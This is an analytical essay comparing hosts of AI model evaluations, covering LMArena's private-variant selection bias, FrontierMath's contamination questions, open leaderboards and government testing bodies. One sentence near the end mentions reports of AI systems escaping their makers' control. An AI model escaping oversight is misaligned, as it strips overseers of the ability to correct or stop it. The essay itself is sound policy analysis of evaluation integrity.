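LMArena's main defence was that fresh votes after release drive the bias to zero. This is true for equally good variants, but the speed depends on what happens to the votes from private testing. If Arena discards them, the expected bias vanishes immediately. If it pools them with the new ones, the remaining bias is proportional to the old votes' share of the total. A model with 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 fresh ones would keep 60% of its bias, or nearly 8 of the original 13 points. It would need 27,000 fresh votes to bring the bias down to about one point.

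Fresh votes remove much less of the best variant's lead when the variants differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant has 3,000 votes. The best should score about 42 points above the average. Roughly 38 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and voting after release would remove only the other 4, which reflect luck.

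LMArena regards the rest as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. The published score would accurately measure what Arena's voters prefer. But a developer that picks among 27 candidates by their appeal to those voters may pass over one that is better at other work, and a buyer would mistake the resulting lead for general quality. A rival that entered only one candidate would also look weaker than it was. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, had also become suspicious of Arena's rankings.

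The fresh votes must also be for the same model that the public uses. In April 2025, Meta placed a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 on Arena but released a different version to the public. Users could not have learned how good the public version was from further votes for the tuned one, however many there were.

### The changes since April 2025

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has fully adopted one of them, the list of retired models.

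| Recommendation | Arena's policy in May 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Private results go only to the developer | No change |
| Limit private variants per developer | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule | No such rule |
| Choose pairings to reduce statistical uncertainty | Extra weight for new and leading models | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
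| List every retired model | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |

Arena rejected the first recommendation because it thought showing scores for models that the public can't test "makes no sense," TechCrunch reported. That is a reasonable argument for withholding scores until release, but not for hiding how many variants the developer tried, which is the number readers need to correct for selection. The ARC Prize Foundation has shown that a host can test a model privately and still commit to publishing the result after release.

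Arena also made changes beyond those in the table. In May 2025 LMArena began marking a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By April 2026 Arena marked as "preliminary" the score of any model it had tested anonymously before release, but no longer said how many fresh votes would remove the mark. When Arena publishes a score before a model's release, it also requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they differ, which would have caught Meta's substitution.

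Arena has become less open with its data. In 2025 it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In its 2026 policy, it promises to release only "a fraction" of its data. Outsiders can still examine the method, but they need all the votes to check the ranking.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated policy that appears to be more recent, still lets developers test several variants and sets no limit on how many. It guarantees that at least 20% of comparisons involve only public models and that every comparison includes at least one public model. Up to 80% of comparisons could therefore include an unreleased model, and up to 40% of the answers visitors judge could come from one. Arena shares those conversations with the developers to help them improve their models. Volunteers who think they are ranking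 AI models may be doing product research for developers much of the time.

### Artificial Analysis and Scale AI

Artificial Analysis, another commercial host, runs models through a set of benchmarks and combines the results into a single index. It also measures the models' price and speed. It earns money from subscriptions and private benchmarking for companies, including AI developers, so it has the same kind of conflict of interest as Arena. But its index does not depend on visitors' votes, and a developer can't raise its score by having its models shown more often. The main risks are the choice of weights and contamination, since some of the benchmarks are public.

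In 2024 Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers, launched leaderboards based on private questions and expert judgments. To limit leaks, it said it would feature a model only the first time its developer encountered the questions. This rule is much stricter than Arena's, because a developer that gets only one attempt can't keep the best of 27. Scale's weakness was that it scored its own customers' models.

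In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The shares carried no votes, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept his seat on Scale's board. Google and OpenAI moved to end or reduce their business with Scale. Regardless of their view of Scale's leaderboards, they had reason to worry that Meta would learn their plans from the training data they ordered.

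Their departure supports the claim that customers punish a loss of independence, but the threat of losing them did not stop the sale. Reputation restrains owners who rely on a company's future income, but Scale's shareholders received billions of dollars at once from a developer whose models Scale ranked. No evidence has emerged that Scale altered a score in Meta's favour. However, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions bar developers from owning an evaluator, so Scale could not serve as an embedded evaluator at Meta under those conditions.

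## The case for open data and reproducible scoring

Readers of Scale AI's leaderboards had to trust the scores because Scale kept its questions private. Supporters of open data want to make that trust unnecessary. If a host publishes the questions, scoring code, model answers and any human votes, anyone can recompute a score, so it hardly matters who owns or runs the host.

Checking a host's published marks can take very little work. If a host publishes 10,000 marked answers and 5% of the marks are wrong, an outsider who re-marks 100 answers at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^100). A host that wants to cheat can't know which answers others will check, and every developer with a disappointing score has a reason to check some.

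Recomputing a score is easier than reproducing it. Someone who recomputes a score starts from the published answers, so they can catch bad marking but not a host that invented the answers. To catch that, they have to reproduce the score by running the model again under the same conditions. This costs money, gives slightly different answers each time, and becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the model.

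### What a host can open

A host can open its test questions, its scoring code, the models' outputs or its own governance, and many hosts open only some of these.

Publishing a test's questions lets outsiders find mistakes and judge whether the test favours anyone. For example, rivals would soon notice if a host drew most of its programming tasks from one company's software.

Public scoring code lets readers see how much of a score depends on the test software. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI got that score with its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's harness. Readers could compare the two scores because the foundation published both on launch day.

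Public outputs let readers see the answers behind a model's score. After the dispute over Meta's tuned version of Llama 4, Arena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons for public review (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Readers could then see what kind of answer had been winning votes.

Open governance means publishing the host's contracts, funders and rules for entering or withdrawing a model. Without it, outsiders could recompute every published score and still not know that a developer had paid for the test or withheld nine out of ten results. Arena's released data, for example, left out Meta's private tests.

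| What the host publishes | What outsiders can detect | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Faulty or slanted questions | Whether a developer trained on them |
| Scoring code | Marking errors and unfair settings | Whether the host ran that code |
| Model outputs | Wrong marks and false totals | Runs that the host or developer left out |
| Contracts, funders and rules | Payments and privileged access | Friendships and informal pressure |

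### HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) came close to full openness about its tests with HELM. It introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) and released the software and the models' raw answers. CRFM did the same for later leaderboards, and for *HELM Arabic* (2025) it published every request sent to a model and every response.

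CRFM built the Arabic leaderboard with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model appears in the ranking, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard*. Because the leaderboard is open, a rival can download the answers and re-score them instead of having to trust that Arabic.AI got no favours. Re-scoring can't settle whether the right tests were chosen, and a partner could influence that choice, though nothing suggests that Arabic.AI did so improperly.

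In June 2026, CRFM disclosed that a bug had affected the first version of the Arabic leaderboard, which it had launched more than five months earlier. The models' responses had been public during that time. Publishing responses for spot checks helps only if somebody checks them, and a specialised leaderboard may have few readers willing to take the time.

HELM also depended on developers. CRFM acknowledged in the original paper that it used its relationships with them to get the access and resources to test all the models. On 1 June 2026 HELM stopped adding evaluations. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and existing leaderboards available, but parts of the software may stop working as developers change or withdraw their models. Outsiders will still be able to recompute HELM's old scores from the stored answers, but they can reproduce fewer and fewer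 of them by running the models again.

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 for models that anyone could download, and evaluated more than 11,000 of them, according to its *OpenEvals*. Developers submitted their models and Hugging Face ran the tests itself, using public questions and code. Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, told Latent Space that the goal was to evaluate every model in a standard, reproducible way. This meant developers could not choose settings that flattered their own models.

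Even so, Hugging Face found in February 2025 that the leaderboard's software had rejected correct answers to a mathematics test because of their formatting. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions, which raised the average score on that test by 4.66 percentage points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Developers could examine the error and the fix because the code was public, but anyone who had already chosen a model from the earlier ranking had relied on an incorrect order.

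Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. It had replaced the tests in June 2024 because models' scores were levelling off, and keeping up would have meant replacing them again and running thousands more models. A Hugging Face employee, burtenshaw, welcomed the many leaderboards that other groups had built, and thought sharing the work was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". One user protested that the leaderboard had only needed new tests every few months, and that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their models. The user had a point, since a collection of specialised leaderboards doesn't give small developers a common test that someone else runs for them.

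In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a different kind of replacement, Community Evals. Benchmark owners can host a leaderboard beside their questions, and the site collects scores stored with each model. Anyone can propose a result, and a badge marks those that others can reproduce, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026). InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the system keeps every version of a score, so nobody can quietly change an old one. But Hugging Face now mostly records tests that other people run, and the badge would not show how many attempts a developer had made before submitting its best.

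### Why hosts keep questions secret

A more basic problem with open questions is that they can enter a model's training data even if nobody intends to cheat. Developers train models on text gathered from the web, and people copy popular benchmarks into papers, code repositories and forum posts. A model that could solve 60% of a test without having seen it, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, will score 64% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100). Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find.

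A developer can also make a test less reliable without training on it. If the developer's staff run the test after every change to a model and keep the changes that raise the score, they will gradually fit the model to those particular questions.

Hosts hold questions back. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has argued for "maximum transparency" from evaluators but would still withhold some datasets to prevent contamination and misuse, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, uses proteins whose structures are not yet public.

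When a host keeps its questions secret, readers again have to trust that it wrote good questions and kept them from every developer equally. The host can partly address this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test and releasing the questions afterwards. This proves that it didn't change the questions, but it doesn't show who read them in between.

### FrontierMath

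Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute funded mostly by grants and donations, learned how much can go wrong with a secret test. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, extremely hard mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot, and OpenAI paid for the main version.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out its terms with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. One commentator estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

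Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know any of this. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict instructions to keep the problems from leaking, such as not discussing them by email. Some knew that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had not told them which one.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled o3, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

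That information came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and blamed the contract for the delay. The contract explains only part of the secrecy, because Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told all the contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

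Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people on the forum replied that the agreement should be in writing, and one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that anybody could check it. Others pointed out that the agreement didn't cover testing during development. With access to the whole problem set, OpenAI could score hundreds of small experimental models and learn which design changes helped. A rival that got one score from Epoch for each finished model would learn much less. OpenAI's exclusive access was therefore valuable even if it kept its promise.

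Epoch gave confusing accounts of its main safeguard, a held-out set of problems. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on problems OpenAI had never seen. Under the terms Epoch then published, the 50 held-out problems couldn't provide that test, because OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this weakened the test. He was right, since a company could hire mathematicians to solve the problems, although it would have to cheat deliberately.

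On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own score for the released version of o3, which was about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Several things could explain the gap without OpenAI having trained on the problems. Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 and might also have given the model more computing power or better tools. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different and smaller model. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. But customers who had read the December headline were now using a model that scored less than half as much.

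Epoch has since improved its disclosures and the held-out set. It also added 48 harder problems as Tier 4, and the original set became Tiers 1–3. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI can see all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it can see 28 problems and their solutions, but Epoch withholds the other 20 completely, which answers Romer's objection for that tier.

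If OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI can see.

| Model and problems | Solutions OpenAI can see | Solutions Epoch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% solved | 50% solved |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% solved | 55% solved |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% solved | 42% solved |

On FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's models did much worse on the problems OpenAI can access than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* first reported this pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro. The most likely reason is that the withheld problems are easier, which could also hide a small benefit from memorisation. Epoch could separate the effects of difficulty and memorisation by comparing these gaps with those of Google's or Anthropic's models, which have never had access to either set of problems.

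On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but Epoch found that difference statistically insignificant. With only 53 withheld solutions, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points, so only a gap of roughly 15 points or more would be significant. These results are good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but they couldn't reliably detect an advantage of five points.

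In June 2026 an audit by Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in a similar order. So the errors had understated what AI could do more than they had favoured any company.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026 among its projects with OpenAI, but doesn't give an amount or describe OpenAI's role. OpenAI was an obvious partner because it owned the problems and was the only AI company allowed to read most of them. But because of this exclusive access, a rival couldn't find out if its model had lost marks for a correct answer, and some errors remained for a year and a half. Epoch has now made 12 problems public and promises to disclose any sponsorship or data-access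 agreement with industry.

FrontierMath can no longer separate the best models, because GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark that needs no secret answers. It consists of 68 public problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model trained before then can't have memorised a solution, because none existed. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and may spend no more than $300 per problem. As people publish solutions, Epoch can exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends.

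GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra many more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Epoch published those results separately and left the official score at 3%. A developer choosing its best result could have advertised 7%.

A computer marks the answers and the code is public, so Epoch has little power over the scores. However, it left the choice of problems to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, and admits that his selection was highly subjective. The method also works only when a computer can check answers to problems that nobody has solved, so it would not help a host score medical advice or a contract summary.

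### The Protein Data Bank and GISAID

Biologists have used shared databases for decades, some much more open than others. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, and anyone can download all of it without registering. It began in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The archive continued when its management moved to a group of other American institutions in the late 1990s, and organisations in the United States, Europe and Japan have managed it jointly since 2003.

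Open data has helped scientists catch fraud in the public archive of protein structures. In 2007 crystallographers re-examined the data behind a structure published in *Nature* and found that it lacked features that real crystals produce. The University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded in 2009 that a former researcher there had probably falsified or fabricated 11 structures. Open data let people with no power over the researcher or the archive expose the false structures, although it had not kept them out and some had been there for years.

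GISAID, which shares the genomes of influenza viruses and the virus that causes COVID-19, keeps much more control. Its users must identify themselves and accept terms that forbid them to pass the data on. GISAID says these rules protect the rights of the laboratories that contribute. They have helped it attract data, and Indonesia's health minister described its sharing mechanism as "fair and transparent", according to EncycloReader.

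The same rules let GISAID decide who can check other people's work. In March 2023 it suspended scientists who had used its data in a report on the origin of COVID-19. It restored their access the next day as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025). An investigation by the journal *Science* reported that other researchers had lost access after criticising GISAID. GISAID denied this and said it was working to improve its governance, according to South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

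A larger dispute began on 1 October 2025, when GISAID stopped supplying the data file behind Nextstrain, a project that publishes family trees of viruses. GISAID (2026) cited limited resources and noted that only 79 users had downloaded Nextstrain's data package in seven months. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, replied that the package was a by-product. The file's main purpose was to update Nextstrain's public tree, which still had many daily visitors.

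GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's analysis itself, using settings that Nextstrain supplied. Bedford and Neher thought this was impractical because they continually change their methods. They also wanted to keep their analyses clearly separate from anyone else's. A host that offered to rescore its own leaderboard for a reader who doubted it would raise the same concern.

GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends ending this feed and three others. GISAID said one developer had promised to display only summary data but let people download details of more than 17 million viruses. It stressed that all four recipients kept their ordinary access. If its account is accurate, some of them broke terms they had accepted. But GISAID wrote the terms and investigated the breaches, and the one appeal it described went to its own Compliance Board.

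According to *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026), by February 2026 Nextstrain expected its analyses of GISAID data to remain on hold indefinitely. It continued to update a second set of analyses every week from GenBank and its partner databases, which are open, so GISAID could not stop that work. But the open databases cover fewer parts of the world because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Making a database open does not persuade people to contribute to it, and some contribute to GISAID because of its restrictions.

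Users of an open leaderboard are less able to leave their host than Nextstrain was. They can copy the leaderboard's old questions and scores, but to keep the copy current they would need access to new models and the money to run them. Open data lets outsiders prove that a host marked an answer wrongly or changed an old result, but they still can't stop a developer from hiding its failed attempts or make it supply its next model. Any group could take over HELM's code, for example, but it would have to find funding and build its own relationships with the developers it wanted to score.

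## The case for governments and industry consortia

Supporters of public hosts start from the fact that only a government with legal power can make a developer hand over a model. A private host that publishes a damaging score can lose its access the next day, but such a government can fine a developer that refuses access. Others doubt that any single body deserves so much trust. They would have competing companies control the host jointly and rely on each to stop the others from cheating.

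### The European AI Office's power to demand access

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under its AI Act, the European AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check the developer's compliance or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts who are independent of AI developers to do the testing. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement could start.

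A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

These enforcement powers don't make the office a general scoring host. It must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and the Act doesn't require it to rank models for buyers. The office also pays METR for advice, because legal power doesn't give it expertise.

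The EU has also created work for private evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the code of practice accompanying the Act sets out when developers need independent assessments. However, the code is voluntary, and a developer that signs it may still hire its own evaluator.

### Britain's institute and the 17 days without access

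The UK government's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, has no such powers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. They still judge it highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and evaluators in several countries use Inspect, its free testing software.

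The institute is also well funded by the standards of the field. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The increase is about 16 times the American centre's annual budget.

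The UK AI Security Institute's funding did not protect its access to new models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official explaining, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that the institute had missed out on testing new models.

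The White House dropped its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. But the institute had lost its access because of a foreign government's decision, even though it had published nothing that offended a developer.

A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer caught between two governments might obey its own and delay the British launch. Legal power works best when a government has authority over the company itself or controls a market too large for the company to abandon. Only the United States has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google themselves.

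### The American centre

The US government has so far run its testing centre on voluntary agreements. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

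The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The ability to test in those settings is a strong argument for a public host, separate from any legal power to compel testing, because a charity can't check a model's answers about weapons against secret information. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, accepts that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where companies may lack the data or expertise.

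The public learns little from this work. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The centre also lacked a permanent leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

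In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people think, but the White House also has its own dealings with the companies under test. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

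The government could reassure outsiders by publishing its rules. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot check whether every developer faces the same tests.

Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by establishing it in law. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Public money can still lapse, however. To protect the centre's findings as well, the law would need to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results.

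NIST has a longer record as a neutral host in other fields. Since 1992 it has run TREC, a series of comparative tests of text-search systems. Participants agree not to advertise their results, which removes much of the commercial motive for gaming the tests. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform to grade AI models on data it keeps exclusive, according to Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. An advertising ban would be harder to apply to this platform, because news of a ranking would spread even if developers never mentioned it.

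### Buyers, promoters and rivals

Governments buy AI systems, so they want accurate scores as much as anyone. But a department that has already committed to a model has less reason to welcome proof that the model is unsafe.

Governments also bring in contractors, who may have conflicts of interest. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the American centre. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. Meta had bought 49% of Scale the year before. Nothing suggests that this affected the benchmark, but an agency comparing Meta's models with others should know about Meta's stake.

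Governments want their own AI industries to grow. The British plan that included money for security also promised to "scale up home grown AI firms", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that under the same plan, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. The government is putting in £100 million. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but a government that depends on two developers for one project has a reason not to embarrass them in another.

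Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more to promote industry, by helping British evaluation companies become trusted suppliers in a market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute's expertise would probably improve those companies' work. But it would be awkward for the institute to report that a company's tests were poor after helping that company win contracts.

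Rivalry between countries creates a more direct conflict of interest. One stated purpose of NIST's agreements with developers is to better understand "the state of international AI competition". In 2025 its centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found the Chinese models behind in performance, cost and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. A buyer in Brazil or Kenya would have good reason to want the same comparison from someone other than the government of DeepSeek's competitors, even though the centre described its methods and its findings may well be correct.

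Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this gives Britain an opening to act as an honest broker, because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and the September dispute showed how much the British institute relies on American consent.

Official priorities can also change with an election. In March 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) concluded that developers' self-assessments were unlikely to be enough. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) called independence "crucial to sustain public trust". In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. His request followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, so the case for outside evaluation had hardly weakened.

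One safeguard is for several governments to test together, so that no single government can skew the result. They already have a forum for this, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, Britain and the United States. It has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and now concentrates on measurement, according to *Best Practice*, its guide for private evaluators. Shared methods make results easier to compare across countries, but one member can still ask developers to keep their models from another, as Britain found.

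### How MLCommons sets competitors to watch each other

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities, is the best-developed example of joint control by competitors. Its main benchmark, MLPerf, dates from 2018 and measures how fast computer systems can train and run AI models. The companies it scores are therefore mostly chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud providers, and they also help write the benchmark's rules.

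Working groups of members choose the tasks and decide what counts as completing one. A training test, for instance, measures how long a model takes to reach a fixed level of quality. Companies that enter the "closed" division must use an equivalent model, so a faster time reflects better hardware or software. The "open" division lets them change the model.

In MLPerf, each company runs the tests on its own machines. It has to repeat a training test several times, and MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs before averaging the rest, so nobody can publish a single lucky run. All entrants submit their results and code by the same deadline, then have some weeks to examine each other's entries before the public sees them.

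A company that suspects a rival of breaking the rules files an objection, citing the rule and the offending lines of code. A review committee made up mostly of entrants tries to reach agreement and votes if it can't. The accused company may correct its entry, move it to the open division or withdraw it. MLCommons then publishes the remaining results together, along with the code.

Because competitors review each other's entries, MLPerf gets reviewers that no charity could afford to hire. AMD's engineers know where Nvidia might hide a shortcut, and AMD gains if they find one. MLPerf's rules for testing how well systems run trained models also call for an audit of one randomly chosen entry and let the committee select another. If 25 companies entered, each would have only a 4% chance of the random audit, so MLPerf relies mostly on rivals to catch cheating.

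The public still doesn't see every result, because a company can withdraw a disappointing one before publication, and the competitors who saw it have to keep it confidential. Companies can also choose not to submit results. AMD launched its MI300X chip in December 2023 but first entered it in MLPerf in August 2024, so for eight months buyers had no official comparison with Nvidia's chips.

Member companies fund MLCommons through dues, and each organisation has one vote in a working group. Its first board, in 2020, had people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and one Harvard professor. Equal votes prevent the richest company from outvoting the others. But working groups meet often, and a company that can spare engineers to draft proposals will have more influence than one that only votes.

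Non-members can use the software and read the published results. If they advertise scores that haven't gone through the review, they have to state that MLCommons hasn't verified them. Non-members have no vote on the tasks, so a start-up whose chip excels at unusual work would have to join and then persuade its competitors to add a test it would win.

Competitors in a consortium also have little reason to object to a task that benefits them all, such as one that makes this year's machines look far better than last year's. Customers might object, but they can't vote unless they join too.

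### Members and non-members in AILuminate

In December 2024 MLCommons applied its approach to safety with AILuminate, which grades chatbots from "poor" to "excellent" on how often they respond unsafely to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons runs the official test itself, whereas MLPerf leaves that to the companies. The test uses 12,000 secret prompts, and other AI models judge the answers.

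The working group behind the benchmark, which MLCommons announced in 2023, included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the benchmark later graded. The first results show no obvious favouritism. Models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest Llama model from Meta, a founding member of MLCommons, earned only "good". No model earned "excellent". The only "poor" grade went to OLMo, a research model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

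Members had more scope to influence the scale. AILuminate grades a model against a reference system, and a "very good" model must give fewer than half as many unsafe answers as the reference. If the reference answered unsafely 4% of the time, a model with a rate of 1.8% would be "very good". If the working group chose a safer reference with a rate of 3%, the same model would drop to "good".

Members also had a better chance to prepare, although AILuminate graded them by the same standard as non-members. MLCommons wrote a second set of 12,000 prompts for practice and released 1,200 of them to everyone, but only members could get access to the rest. A developer with ten times as many practice prompts has a better chance to tune its model to the style of the test, much as Arena's data helps the developers that receive most of it. MLCommons could fix this by giving the full practice set to every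 developer it grades.

### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose funding evaluations with developers' money without letting developers choose the evaluator. They base the proposal on a German association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect steam boilers after one exploded in a brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices.

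Boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections, since an explosion would destroy their own factories. The comparison with AI is weak on this point because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people other than its developer. Koivula and Tlaie partly address this by calling for liability laws that would make developers pay for the damage, and for lower insurance premiums for developers that accept credible assessments.

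Under their plan, each leading developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its annual investment in general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. They estimate that these companies each invest between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would match the American centre's whole budget.

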